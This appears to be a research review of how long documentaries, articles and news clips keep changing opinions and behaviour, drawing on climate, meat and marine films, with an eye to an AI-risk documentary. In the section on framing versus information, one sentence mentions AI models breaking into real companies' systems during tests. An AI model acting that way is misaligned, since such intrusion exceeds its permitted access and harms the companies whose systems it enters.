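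Loud opposition to a film also isn't necessarily backlash. The preacher Jerry Falwell called *The Day After* a preemptive strike against deterrence and demanded equal time on ABC, and Buckley attacked it in his magazine. Both opposed the film's apparent message before it aired, so their hostility does not show that it changed anyone's views. Dislike among ordinary viewers doesn't show that either. A television news program followed a couple who supported nuclear deterrence, and the husband said afterwards that the film hadn't changed his opinion because he thought it was propaganda.

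An average over everyone in a randomized experiment can hide a backlash among a minority, but researchers can detect it by looking separately at the people who disagreed with the message beforehand. Interest in backlash grew after Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in *When Corrections Fail* (2010) that conservatives who read a correction about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq became more convinced that the weapons had existed.

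Larger experiments have mostly failed to find a backfire effect. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people, choosing politically divisive claims on which a backfire seemed most likely. No correction reliably made people believe the false claim more. Guess and Coppock's three experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment, tested opinions about policy as well as facts. One used a nationally representative sample and the other two recruited people online. People on both sides tended to move, if at all, in the direction of the information they received.

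Backlash among viewers therefore seems rare, though these experiments used short messages rather than a two-hour film, and some viewers of a frightening documentary might react differently. A public reply to a film could still reduce its effect on opinion, even if no viewer reacts against the film. If a documentary about AI leads technology companies to run a large advertising campaign, the campaign may persuade people who never saw the film and may make the film's effect on its viewers fade sooner. An experiment that randomly assigns the film would miss most of this effect, because the advertisements would also reach the comparison group.

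## Climate films: An Inconvenient Truth and The Age of Stupid

Climate documentaries probably resemble documentaries about AI risk more than *The Day After* does, because they make factual arguments about a danger that the press, industry and political parties disagree about. Researchers followed the effects of two of them, *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) and *The Age of Stupid* (2009), for one to 15 months. Audiences were more willing to act right after the films. A month later, few viewers of *An Inconvenient Truth* had acted, and within about three months the attitudes of *The Age of Stupid*'s viewers had mostly returned to where they were before the film.

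### Knowledge, concern and willingness to act

*An Inconvenient Truth* is built around a lecture on global warming by Al Gore, the former US vice president. Nolan (2010), in *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases*, studied a group of moviegoers and a group of students. Across the two studies, people knew more about global warming after watching, were more concerned about it and were more willing to reduce their own emissions.

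Right after a film, it is easy for viewers to say they are willing to act, and some may say so because they think the researchers want to hear it. When Nolan asked viewers a month later what they had done, few had followed through, according to The Conversation. A month may be too short to insulate a house or replace a car, but it is long enough to drive less or turn down the heating.

*Investigating the long-term impacts of climate change communications on individuals' attitudes* (Howell, 2014) describes a useful precaution that Nolan took. Some participants skipped the questions about their intentions at the screening and answered only the later survey. This helps to show whether stating an intention changed what people did, but measuring the film's effect would require a comparison group who had not seen it.

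In *An inconvenient truth?*, Beattie, Sale and McGuire (2011) ran an experiment with clips from the film to test a claim that information about global warming can backfire. An earlier study had found that better-informed people felt less responsible for the problem and less concerned about it, but that was only a correlation. According to The Conversation's *Ten years on*, British research with clips found that people felt more empowered and more motivated to change how they lived.

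Gore himself could have been a discounting cue, since some viewers would distrust a Democratic politician. In December 2008, communication researchers tested this on 274 students at two American universities, using four versions of a clip about three and a half minutes long. The words were the same in every version. Gore delivered them as a lecture in the first, an actor playing a Harvard climate scientist delivered them as a lecture in the second and in an interview in the third, and an unnamed narrator spoke them over the graphics in the fourth.

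Gore did no worse than the scientist. Students who watched him were also more inclined to discuss the subject with others than students who heard the narrator, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. Unpleasant feelings such as fear and anger accounted for about a third of that difference. But the researchers did not include a group that watched no clip, and they left out 73 students who quit before the clip ended. If students who disliked Gore quit more often, the result overstates his effect.

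About 38% of the students in this experiment had already seen the whole film, and they were no more inclined than the others to look for information, discuss the subject or persuade friends. This is weak evidence that the film had little lasting effect, because the students had chosen whether to see it, and the clip may have brought the others up to the same level.

### Carbon offsets near cinemas

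Jacobsen (2011), in *The Al Gore Effect*, used sales records for carbon offsets instead of surveys. A carbon offset is a payment toward a project, such as renewable energy or reforestation, intended to cancel out some of the buyer's emissions. The nonprofit Carbonfund gave Jacobsen its records of 12,902 offsets from March 2006 to March 2008, including each buyer's zip code. The distributor of *An Inconvenient Truth* gave him a list of the 1,389 zip codes where the film had played.

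He compared zip codes within 10 miles of a cinema that showed the film with those farther away. The nearby areas were richer, better educated and more densely populated, and people there bought more offsets all along. Jacobsen therefore compared changes over time:

effect of the film = change in purchases near cinemas − change in purchases elsewhere

This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that purchases in the two kinds of area would have grown at about the same rate without the film. Growth rates were similar before the release and again from a few months after it, so the assumption is believable for the summer in between.

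In June and July 2006, when *An Inconvenient Truth* made 82% of its US box office, carbon offset purchases near cinemas rose by about 50% relative to purchases elsewhere. Jacobsen's estimates range from 45% to 63%, depending on the statistical model. The rise was about 50% within five miles of a cinema and 26% between five and ten miles, though the 26% could be due to chance. There was weaker evidence of a smaller effect in August and September, and the effect was close to zero by October.

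The decline by October is very weak evidence that viewers had lost interest, because Carbonfund's offsets typically covered a year. Someone who bought one in June had no reason to buy another in October, however worried they still were. A better test is June and July 2007, when the first offsets ran out. Purchases near cinemas did not rise again then, and Jacobsen concludes that people who bought an offset because of the film did not buy another a year later.

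This is weaker evidence of fading than it appears. Carbonfund sent no renewal reminders, so some buyers may simply have forgotten to renew. The film also came out on DVD in November 2006, so people who lived far from a cinema could see it. If some of them then bought offsets, the gap between the two areas would have narrowed even if the original viewers were still just as concerned.

Renewals would also have been hard to detect. Jacobsen estimates that the film led to only about 182 extra purchases from Carbonfund in the summer of 2006. His averages imply that Carbonfund sold about 450 offsets a month in the nearby zip codes over the whole period, so if all 182 buyers had renewed, purchases in the two summer months of 2007 would have been about 20% higher than otherwise. His main estimate for 2006, a 45% rise, was only moderately statistically significant, so he could easily have missed a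 20% rise. But his data make it unlikely that there was a second surge as large as the first.

Measuring purchases has advantages over using a questionnaire. The buyers did not know that anyone was studying them, so they had no reason to please a researcher, and nobody could drop out of the sample. They also spent their own money, about $100 for an average offset.

But the records don't include what the buyers believed, or even whether they had seen the film. A viewer who became much more worried but thought offsets were useless would not appear in them, and a buyer may have been worried for years and needed only a prompt. Jacobsen quotes a *Time* article suggesting that the film drew people who already cared. He found that the effect was slightly larger in conservative areas, though not significantly.

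The film led few people to act. If other sellers' sales rose by the same proportion as Carbonfund's, it led to about 7,280 extra offsets nationwide, or one for every 500 of its roughly 3.7 million cinema viewers. At that rate, the estimated 106,000 people who saw *The AI Doc* in cinemas would have made about 200 comparable purchases.

Jacobsen also mentions Pew Research Center polls in which the share of Americans who believed that human activity was warming the earth rose from 41% to 50% between June and July 2006. He thinks the film plausibly caused some of this rise. But less than 2% of American adults saw it in cinemas, so even if it had changed every viewer's mind, the national figure would have risen by less than two points. Publicity and conversations about the film could have contributed to the rest of the rise, but so could other news and polling error.

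### The Age of Stupid after 15 months

*The Age of Stupid* mixes documentary and fiction. Pete Postlethwaite plays an old man living alone in 2055, after climate change has devastated the world. The man watches real footage from 2008 and asks why people did not save themselves. The filmmakers wanted to turn 250 million viewers into climate activists.

*Lights, camera … action?* (Howell, 2011) reports a survey of people who saw *The Age of Stupid* at an Edinburgh cinema during its opening week in March 2009. Howell approached people in the foyer at 21 screenings and gave them one questionnaire to fill in before the film and another for right after it. Of the 241 people who completed both, 162 answered a third questionnaire 10 to 14 weeks later, and 104 of those answered a fourth in June 2010, 15 months after the film.

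These viewers were not typical of the public. Before the film started, 82% were already very concerned about climate change, 62% had donated in the past year to a group that campaigned on it, and 36% were actively involved in one. Most had come because of the subject, whereas only 5% of a British audience surveyed for *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 Hollywood disaster movie about climate change, had come because they were interested in climate change or environmental films.

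| Share who agreed, among the 104 who answered all four surveys | Before | Right after | 10 to 14 weeks | 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I feel motivated to do something about climate change | 94.0% | 95.1% | 92.3% | 90.4% |
| I can do something to stop it getting worse | 89.2% | 94.1% | 88.4% | 86.5% |
| I do as much as I can about it | 66.0% | 52.0% | 60.2% | 64.5% |
| It is worth lobbying politicians about it | 89.1% | 88.3% | 83.7% | 79.9% |
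| I fear humanity will not do enough to prevent catastrophe | 85.2% | 87.1% | 89.5% | 88.4% |

The film made people feel more motivated and more able to do something. The table understates this because many people who already agreed came to agree more strongly. Both effects had disappeared by the third survey and did not return.

The film also made viewers more self-critical. The share who thought they were already doing as much as they could fell by 14 points, and this change faded more slowly. Among the 162 people in the third survey, agreement with this view was still somewhat lower than before the film, but after 15 months it was back to about where it began.

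Concern hardly changed, probably because most people were already at the top of the scale. Of the 241 viewers, 81.7% were very concerned before the film and 83.3% right after it. Yet when Howell asked them directly, 52% said their concern had increased a lot. Their concern may have risen without changing their answers, since the scale had no higher point to choose, or they may have wanted to give credit to a film they liked. After 15 months, 78.8% of those still in the study were very concerned, down from 86.5% of the same people before the film, but the drop was not statistically significant.

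Belief in lobbying politicians fell below its starting level and stayed there. Howell suggests that the cause may have been a political scandal rather than a backlash against the film. Between the screenings and the third survey, the British press revealed that members of Parliament had been misusing their expenses, which would have made people less hopeful about politicians. Without a comparison group, there is no way to tell whether the film affected this belief.

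Howell had no comparison group, and she thinks she most likely underestimated the film's lasting effect as a result, because viewers' concern might have fallen further if they had not seen it. She could also have overestimated the effect, if people who never saw the film became more concerned over those 15 months.

People who were very concerned before the film were more likely to stay in the study. They made up 82% of the original group, 85% of those who answered the third survey and 87% of those who answered the fourth. They had little room to become more worried, and Howell suggests that the film might have a clearer lasting effect on people who care less about the subject at first. The results of the Harvard talk on AI risk fit this suggestion, since the people who had heard least about the subject changed most.

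### Viewers' own accounts of what changed

At the third survey, about 60% of respondents reported at least one action that they attributed to *The Age of Stupid*, including 28% who said they were trying harder to raise awareness among people they knew and 12% who had written to a politician. People who also answered the fourth survey, a year later, reported an average of about 8.5 out of 13 climate-friendly actions both times. Howell did not ask about these actions before the film, so the results show that people kept their habits but not that the film started them.

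Of the 104 people in the final survey, 20 had said earlier that, because of the film, they were planning that year's vacations without flying. Nine of them flew anyway and 11 did not, almost exactly the split Howell would have expected if the plans had made no difference. People who had planned not to fly for other reasons were much more likely to keep to their plans. Twenty people are too few to prove anything, but an intention formed in a cinema may well not last as long as one held for years.

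For most actions, a larger share of people credited the film in the fourth survey, after 15 months, than had done so after 10 to 14 weeks. For green electricity, the share rose from 4% to 13%. This may not be a sleeper effect on behavior, because for many of the actions, half or more of the people who credited the film had said in the earlier survey that they were already doing the same thing for other reasons. Still, a few people may have needed a year to change their electricity supplier.

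Howell explains that people forget why they started doing something, and that viewers who sympathized with the film were too ready to credit it. Earlier questions about the film in the same questionnaire may also have encouraged them to do so. A survey that asks people a year later whether *The AI Doc* changed their behavior could likewise make the film's influence seem to have grown when people had only become worse at remembering what they did before it.

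### Forgetting and being argued back

Viewers can return to their old opinions because they forget a film's arguments or because somebody persuades them that the film was wrong. A reminder might fix the first problem, but the second would require an answer to the critics. The cinema surveys cannot separate the two. *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* (Nyhan, Porter and Wood, 2022) reports an experiment that comes closer to doing so.

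MPR News' *Factual climate change reporting can influence Americans positively, but not for long* (2022) describes a study in which researchers surveyed the same Americans four times and randomly assigned what each person read about climate change. In the first survey, people read accurate science coverage. In the second and third, they might get more science coverage, an opinion article skeptical of climate science, or an article about the partisan debate. The fourth survey had 2,898 respondents.

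Right after reading the science coverage, people had more accurate beliefs about climate change and supported government action on it more. Both gains shrank in later surveys. Skeptical opinion articles weakened them further, but articles about partisan conflict did not.

Some of the gain therefore faded even when the researchers showed people nothing that argued against it. Participants may have forgotten what they learned, but they could also have seen skeptical claims in their ordinary news, and any demand effect from the first survey would have worn off. The extra loss among people who read a skeptical article is better evidence that opposing arguments reduced the gain, because the researchers assigned the articles at random. Porter told GW Today that such articles "all but eliminated" the benefit of the science coverage. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to reject the scientific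 consensus after reading them.

The partisan articles did not undo the message, but a claim that it was wrong did. This suggests that reminding people that a subject is political is not enough to undo a message. If the same is true of AI, a news story about senators disagreeing over regulation would weaken a documentary's effect less than a column arguing that fears of extinction are baseless.

Opposing messages can change beliefs within minutes, too soon for forgetting to explain the change. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* reports an experiment in which 2,167 people estimated the percentage of climate scientists who agree that humans are causing climate change.

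| What people read | Change in the agreement they perceived among scientists |
|---|---|
| A message about the scientific consensus | About +20 points |
| A message denying the consensus | -9 points |
| The consensus message and then the denial | About 0 |

These numbers also show why a comparison group matters on a contested subject. Suppose everyone eventually hears the denial. People who heard the consensus message first are back where they started, while people who heard only the denial are 9 points lower. The consensus message's effect has fallen from 20 points to 9, a persistence ratio of 45%, but a before-after study would find no remaining effect. Howell's study of *The Age of Stupid* could have missed a lasting effect in the same way, because it compared viewers only with their earlier selves.

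In the same experiment, warning people beforehand about politically motivated attempts to spread misinformation protected part of what they had learned about the consensus from the opposing message. Such warnings also wear off. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* describes an experiment in which people saw a misleading petition about climate science immediately, about 10 days or about 30 days after reading a warning. Some read the warning again after 10 days. More broadly, the paper reports that reminders that strengthen people's memory of a warning help its effect last, so forgetting probably explains part of the decline.

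Repetition can also make people more likely to believe skeptical claims, even without a good argument. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people who accept climate science rated skeptical claims as truer when they had seen them before. Repetition raised their ratings of claims that agreed with climate science by a similar amount. A viewer sees a documentary once, perhaps twice, but may hear the opposing claims every week. A film's backers can reduce this disadvantage by repeating its claims after release.

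All of this can happen without viewers rejecting a film when they see it. Nyhan (2021), in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, argues that false beliefs survive for reasons other than backlash. An experiment with 935 climate skeptics, *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, supports his argument. Reading one newspaper article about climate change raised their belief that the problem is urgent by 0.23 standard deviations compared with reading an unrelated article. Their overall attitudes, including policy support and donations, moved by only 0.07 standard deviations. The researchers measured both effects right after participants read the article.

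These experiments show that opposing messages make persuasion fade faster on one contested subject. They do not compare contested subjects with uncontested ones, and they used short texts, which people may forget sooner than a film. The closest comparison in the older research comes from Mooseheart, where the effect of the antiwar films shrank much faster than that of the crime films. But war was in the news that autumn, and news can change minds without anyone arguing against a film.

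## Documentaries about meat and marine conservation

Howell and Nolan followed viewers of climate films without a comparison group. Several researchers studying films about eating meat improved on this by showing some participants a placebo film and surveying everyone again later. One film greatly increased the share of people who said they would eat less meat, but a survey about two weeks later found no detectable effect on what people reported eating. A clip from another film still affected which meals students ordered a week later, but only about half as much as on the day they saw it.

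### Three trials of Good For Us

Mathur, Peacock and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of a Theory-Informed Documentary to Reduce Consumption of Meat*, ran three randomized trials of *Good For Us*, a 20-minute documentary made by the animal welfare group The Humane League. The film argues for a plant-based diet on health, environmental and animal welfare grounds. It cuts from chickens in a factory farm to packaged chicken in a supermarket, and a narrator says that young people increasingly want vegetarian and vegan food. The researchers added a screen at the end with links to practical tips.

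The researchers recruited 649 Americans through Prolific for the first trial and randomly assigned them to watch *Good For Us* or a placebo film, a 20-minute talk by Brené Brown about shame. The invitation did not mention meat. About 12 days later, they invited the same people to what looked like an unrelated survey, which asked what they had eaten in the past week. To hide their interest in meat, the researchers included questions on refined grains and sweetened drinks that they never analyzed, and they did not ask about diet before the film. Only 3% of the people who had seen *Good For Us* guessed that the researchers wanted to reduce meat eating, compared with 1% of the placebo group.

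Of the original participants, 574 (88%) answered the second survey. Those who had seen *Good For Us* reported eating 0.33 ounces less meat, dairy and eggs per week than the comparison group, which is practically nothing.

The researchers recruited 665 people for another trial from a Stanford University registry of nutrition research volunteers, and tried to make the film more effective. They stopped it three times to ask questions about its content, then invited viewers to pledge to reduce or give up particular foods. Viewers who pledged chose a date and a strategy, and a week later got an email reminder of both. Although 60% of viewers made at least one pledge, the film's effect on what people reported eating after 14 days was again small and uncertain. Only 217 people (33%) answered the 14-day survey.

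The remaining trial used the design of most earlier research. The researchers showed the same two films to 300 new people from Prolific and asked them immediately afterward how their consumption of meat and animal products was likely to change over the next seven days.

| Trial | When people answered | Measure | Effect of *Good For Us* (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific, 649 people | About 12 days later | Meat, dairy and eggs eaten in the past week | -0.33 ounces (-6.12 to +5.46) |
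| Stanford registry, 665 people | 14 days later | Meat, dairy and eggs eaten in the past week | -2.46 ounces (-8.78 to +3.85) |
| Prolific, 300 people | Right after | Share who intended to cut down | 68% against 20%, or 3.42 times as many (2.49 to 4.92) |
| Prolific, 300 people | Right after | Meat, dairy and eggs eaten in the week before the film | -4.07 ounces (-11.74 to +3.60) |

The rise in intentions was larger than in any of the 100 studies in an earlier review by some of the same researchers. Based on that trial alone, anyone would have expected the film to change many people's diets.

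The two trials with a delay also measured attitudes, which are closer to what a film about AI risk tries to change. After 12 days, people who had seen *Good For Us* rated animal welfare as 0.13 standard deviations more important than the comparison group did (-0.03 to 0.29), and in the Stanford trial the difference was 0.10. Neither difference was statistically significant. Interest in activism was 0.17 standard deviations higher among viewers in the first trial but slightly lower among viewers in the Stanford trial. The film may have had a small effect on attitudes that lasted two weeks, but not a large one.

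### Why did intentions rise but not eating?

A demand effect could explain the contrast, since it was easy for viewers to say they would eat less meat. Or viewers may have sincerely intended to eat less but not done so, out of habit or because their families kept cooking the same dinners. The film's effect could also have faded. The survey on day 12 covered roughly days 5 to 12, so if viewers had eaten less meat for four days and then gone back to normal, the researchers would have missed the reduction.

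Mathur and colleagues tested for a demand effect by asking people in the intentions trial what they had eaten in the week before the film. The film could not have changed that, but its viewers still reported eating 4.07 ounces less than the comparison group. That difference is about as large as the effects such studies usually find, so the researchers suspect that some of those findings come from demand effects. But the confidence interval includes zero, so the test doesn't establish a demand effect. It may also be a poor guide to demand effects on intentions, since it is easier to exaggerate a plan than to misreport last week's meals.

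Peacock (2022), summarizing the research in *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat*, wrote that even very large changes in intention did not change behavior. This claim is stronger than the data support. The average viewer said only that they would "somewhat decrease" consumption. If the film led an extra 48% of viewers to cut down, as the intentions trial suggests, and each of them ate 8 ounces less per week, average weekly consumption would fall by 3.8 ounces, which is well within the confidence intervals of both trials that measured eating.

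No persistence ratio is possible here, because the researchers measured intentions on the day and eating later. To tell the three explanations apart, they would need to measure both at several times, using surveys that look unrelated to the film and records of what people buy. Each explanation predicts a different set of results:

| Effect of the film on | If it was a demand effect | If people never carried out their intentions | If the effect decayed |
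|---|---|---|---|
| Intentions, in a disguised survey the next day | None | Large | Large |
| Meat purchases in the first three days | None | None | Clear drop |
| Intentions, in a disguised survey two weeks later | None | Still large | Small or none |
| Meat purchases two weeks later | None | None | Small or none |

The real answer could be a mixture, and the sizes of these effects would then show how much each explanation contributes.

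The Vegan Society's *Research briefing* covers a randomized trial that used purchase records to study the effect of giving people information and encouraging them to change voluntarily. The probability of buying a meal with meat fell by 4.6 percentage points, and some of the change lasted through the academic year. So information can change what people eat for months, though the trial did not test a film. Most attempts have been less successful. Green, Smith and Mathur (2024), in *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, analyzed the most rigorous trials and concluded that no persuasive message was a well-validated way to reduce total consumption of meat and animal products.

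### How small an effect could the trials rule out?

Peacock's summary started an exchange with two colleagues at the research organization Rethink Priorities. David Reinstein thought the first trial's confidence interval was narrow enough to show that the film had little or no effect. He put average American consumption at about 80 ounces a week, so the interval would extend less than 10% of that in either direction, but he wasn't certain that this counted as narrow.

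Peter Wildeford disagreed. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.24 standard deviations, and he said that interventions on behalf of animals usually have smaller effects, even on attitudes. He asked how large the effect would be if 3-5% of viewers stopped eating meat, a share he considered optimistic.

Peacock replied that the interval was about a burger a week in either direction, which seemed reasonably precise to him. Using Reinstein's figure, he calculated that average consumption would fall by 0.8 ounces if 1% of viewers gave up meat, and by 4 ounces if 5% did. He agreed that the trial was too small to detect a 0.8-ounce drop.

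He also suggested combining the two trials with a delay. He gave the Stanford trial's effect as -1.72 ounces, but that is the result for Democrats with at least a two-year college degree. The result for everyone is -2.46 ounces. Combining the full results, weighted by their precision, gives a reduction of about 1.3 ounces, with an interval from 5.6 ounces less to 3.0 more. The trials therefore can't rule out that one viewer in 20 gave up meat. Detecting the effect of one viewer in 100 doing so would take roughly 32,000 people in each group.

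One analysis produced a much larger estimate that is hard to believe. Mathur and colleagues estimated that *Good For Us* reduced consumption by 8.78 ounces in the first trial among people who passed a test of whether they had paid attention, a barely statistically significant result. About 76% of the film's viewers passed the test, as did 9% of the comparison group by guessing. If the film affected only attentive people, its effect on them should have been about one and a half times the overall effect, or half an ounce.

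Mathur and colleagues point out that small effects can matter when a film has a large audience. But online audiences may not watch much of a film. The Humane League's 2019 advertising brought 13 million visits to websites showing this film and similar material, and visitors watched for a total of 8 million minutes, or about 37 seconds per visit.

James Ozden asked Peacock whether a documentary might have a delayed effect that emerges after later experiences. Peacock thought the effect was more likely to fade, and said his earlier review weakly supported this because studies with longer delays had found smaller effects. Someone else asked whether a film might turn a few viewers into activists. Peacock answered that the trials had found no meaningful increase in interest in activism, but an average over a few hundred people would not reveal one or two new activists.

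### Meals ordered a week after Dominion

A newer experiment measured students' meal choices before a film, right after it and a week later. Kramer and Landry (2024), in *Worldviews and Behavior*, registered a plan to show University of Toronto undergraduates either a 16-minute clip about industrial pig farming from the documentary *Dominion* or a placebo film about fungi in forests. Each time, the students chose a meal from a local café's menu. They had about a 50% chance of winning a voucher for one of their three choices, which gave them a reason to choose what they wanted to eat.

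Of the 1,149 students who took part, 1,111 completed the follow-up a week later. According to Faunalytics' *Can Informative Videos Reduce Meat Consumption?*, the share of *Dominion* viewers choosing meat fell by 27% right after the clip and was still 13.5% lower after a week. The share was 90.1% before the clip and 77.9% a week later (Torrella 2025, *Meat consumption is rising. Could this animal cruelty video slow it down?*). The comparison group did not shift significantly toward meatless meals, so about half of the clip's initial effect remained after a week, close to what Coppock found after ten days for political messages.

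This is the best evidence here that a film's effect on behavior can last for at least a week. It is still subject to demand effects, because the follow-up was presented as the second part of the same study. Any particular choice also had only about a one-in-six chance of becoming a real meal, so participants could please the researchers with little risk of getting a meal they didn't want. *Dominion* viewers also reported eating less meat in the week after the clip. The comparison group did too, but its drop was significantly smaller.

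By Reinstein's figure, a 13.5% cut in viewers' total consumption would be nearly 11 ounces a week, which the first trial of *Good For Us* should have detected. Either the *Dominion* clip was more effective than *Good For Us*, or choosing one meal in a survey overstates how much people change their diets. Kramer and Landry told Vox that *Dominion*'s quality might explain why it worked when similar videos hadn't.

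An earlier study ran much longer but lost most of its participants. In *Effects of a documentary on consumer perception of the environmental impact*, Bschaden, Mandarano and Stroebele-Benschop (2020) showed 189 people in Germany either a 25-minute clip from the documentary *Cowspiracy*, a lecture on sustainable nutrition or a placebo film about bridges in Istanbul. A week later, people who saw *Cowspiracy* rated the environmental benefit of eating less meat significantly higher, while those who saw the lecture did not. Reported meat eating did not change significantly in any group.

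After a year there were no differences between the groups. But only 80 people were left, according to Faunalytics' *Using Visual Media To Highlight Meat's Environmental Impact*, and with fewer than 30 per group on average, the study could have detected only a very large difference. All three groups had become somewhat more aware of meat's environmental impact and reported eating less meat, though not significantly. The researchers thought environmental awareness might have been rising throughout Germany, which could explain why all three groups changed. The study shows that *Cowspiracy* changed a belief for a week, but not whether the change lasted a year.

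### Follow-up material after a marine film

The BBC series *Blue Planet II* is the most famous of several ocean films with a reputation for changing behavior. Researchers randomly assigned 150 people to watch it or the older series *The Blue Planet*, then observed whether they chose snacks in plastic or paper packaging. They did this because people's reports of their own preferences can be unreliable, according to Imperial College London's *‘Blue Planet II’ may not have caused a change in plastic preference*. They found no shift away from plastic, but with 150 people they could easily have missed a modest one. The lead researcher, Matilda Dunn, said in Circular Online's *‘Blue Planet II’ may not have caused a change in plastic consumption* that the series may still have got people talking about plastic pollution and made it easier for politicians to act.

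A film's backers can also try to prolong its effect by giving viewers follow-up material. NAAEE's *The Connection Between Environmental Documentary Viewing and Conservation Behavior* summarizes a 2018 study by Karen Hofman and Karen Hughes. In the study, 182 tourism students at the University of Queensland watched *The Sea and Me*, a documentary about the Great Barrier Reef. Hofman and Hughes then divided the students into four groups. One got access to a Facebook group with conservation news, photos and petitions, another got a help sheet with 13 cheap and easy things to do, a third got both, and the last got neither.

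Most students knew and cared more about conservation right after the film, and were more willing to act. Ten weeks later, these gains had shrunk most among students who had received no follow-up material. Only students who had received it reported any improvement in their behavior, and the kind of material made little difference.

This suggests that follow-up material helped the effect last, but the evidence is weak. Only 84 students, about 21 per group, answered the last survey. The summary does not mention random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start. Students who had read a list of 13 useful actions also knew which actions to report.

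Even if the difference was real, the lasting effect may not have come from the film. Every student saw *The Sea and Me*, so the study can't show whether the help sheet would have worked as well without it. The second trial of *Good For Us* with a delay is a reason for doubt, since every viewer who pledged got a reminder email, yet viewers still reported eating about as much as the comparison group. However, eating habits may be harder to change than the actions on the help sheet, and the trial can't show what the email added because it had no group that pledged without getting one.

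The same question applies to follow-up material for a film about AI, such as the discussion guide for *The AI Doc*. An experiment could answer it by randomly assigning people to watch the film or a placebo film and, separately, to receive the guide or not. If people who got the guide with the placebo film were as concerned three months later as people who got it with the real film, the film would have added nothing to the guide's lasting effect.

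## How fast persuasion fades in experiments with repeated surveys

Most of the film trials surveyed people only once or twice after the screening, too few times to show how fast an effect fades. Experiments with articles, news clips and conversations give better evidence, because some had large same-day effects and, in a few, researchers surveyed people again several times or after many months. In most of these experiments, a large part of the effect disappeared within days or weeks, and a smaller part sometimes lasted for months.

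### Why information outlasts framing

In the 18 experiments that Coppock pooled, an average of 44% of the effect remained after ten days, but individual results ranged from none of the effect to almost all of it. Research reports on whether capital punishment deters crime kept 93% of their effect. Wording a gun control question in terms of public safety or individual rights had a strong effect that day but none ten days later.

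Coppock explains the difference with a model in which people answer a survey question by adding up the considerations they have, each with its own weight. Suppose someone's support for regulating AI depends on A, a worry that companies are racing each other, and B, a hope that AI will cure diseases:

support = 0.5 × A + 0.2 × B

A message can frame AI as a race without telling the person anything new. If this raises the weight they put on consideration A from 0.5 to 0.8, their support changes by 0.3 × A. A message can also give new information, such as the news that AI models broke into real companies' systems during tests. If this adds a consideration, C, with a weight of 0.3, support changes by 0.3 × C. When A and C are equally strong, the two messages have the same immediate effect.

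In Coppock's numerical example, the weight on A has fallen to 0.6 by the later survey, leaving an effect of 0.1 × A, a third of the original. The weight on C has fallen only to 0.2, leaving two-thirds of the original effect. He chose these numbers to illustrate his assumption that a raised weight fades faster than a new consideration. The assumption is plausible because a frame works by making something more prominent in a person's mind, where other things soon replace it, while people can recall a fact whenever the subject comes up.

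To test it, he sorted the experiments by how long he expected their effects to last.

| Expected persistence | What the messages mostly did | Effect left after ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Brought to mind things people already knew or felt | 18% |
| Moderate | Linked existing views to another issue, or added a little information | 34% |
| Strong | Gave substantial new information | 58% |

The order matches the model's prediction, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Coppock registered his predictions in advance for ten of the experiments, none of them in the "strong" group. For one experiment in that group, on the Patriot Act, he already knew that the effects had lasted ten days in the original study.

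The 18% for the "weak" group also depends on a single experiment, which told people what economists agreed on and found that 15% of the effect remained. Its estimate was so precise that it gets about 85% of the weight in the group's average. Without it, the average would be about 37%, slightly more than for the "moderate" group. Coppock acknowledges that the experiment could also count as giving people information. The gap between detailed information and everything else is still fairly convincing, but the gap between the "moderate" and "weak" groups isn't.

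Coppock found essentially no relationship between the initial size of an effect and the share of it that remained later.

If he is right about information, a documentary about AI could have a lasting effect on some viewers and a brief one on others. Someone who has never heard that AI companies' own leaders warn of extinction would learn something new. Someone who has followed the news for a year would mostly be reminded of what they already know, and the effect of a reminder should fade faster.

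### Op-eds after ten and thirty days

One of the 18 experiments included a third survey after thirty days. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) randomly assigned people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, to read one of five published opinion pieces or none. The pieces were about Amtrak, climate change, veterans, Wall Street and a flat tax. According to *Errata on Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, 3,571 people took part, and reading a piece moved opinions on its subject by an average of 0.52 standard deviations.

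After ten days, 52% of the effect remained, and after thirty days, 50%. The loss between the two surveys was too small to distinguish from chance, and the pattern was much the same for all five subjects. Coppock calls this pattern a "hockey stick". He suggests that people at first give a new consideration an artificially high weight, which soon falls to a stable level, but that they keep the consideration in mind.

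Readers might instead have remembered their first answers, or what they thought the researchers wanted. To check, the researchers gave half the people in the ten-day survey another op-ed as a distraction, and it made almost no difference. Attrition is a bigger concern, since about 84% of participants answered after ten days and 69% after thirty. However, which op-ed people had read did not significantly affect whether they came back.

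Coppock and colleagues also ran the experiment on 2,181 people they call the elite, such as journalists, lawyers and congressional staff. The initial effect was smaller, at 0.28 standard deviations, probably because these people already knew more of the arguments.

Few people read much about Amtrak or a flat tax in an ordinary month, so they would have come across few arguments against their new opinions. The effect of the climate change op-ed lasted as well as that of the other op-eds, even though the subject is more contested. But in the experiment by Nyhan, Porter and Wood, the gains from climate coverage shrank in later surveys.

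### News clips a week later

Shorter and more partisan messages have given less consistent results. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which Americans read or watched material from Fox News, from MSNBC, or about food or grocery shopping. The third is the closest to a film because it used video. In July 2021, 3,367 people watched either a clip about breaking up large technology companies or one on how to make a fried chicken sandwich. They then chose which of nine companies the government should break up and answered other questions about the industry. A week later, 1,830 of them answered again.

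| Clip and measure | Effect right after | Effect a week later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSNBC, for breakups: number of companies chosen | 0.49 more | 0.23 more | 47% |
| Fox News, against breakups: number of companies chosen | 0.31 fewer | 0.11 fewer | 37% |
| MSNBC: general attitude, toward the clip's view | 0.11 | 0.09 | 78% |
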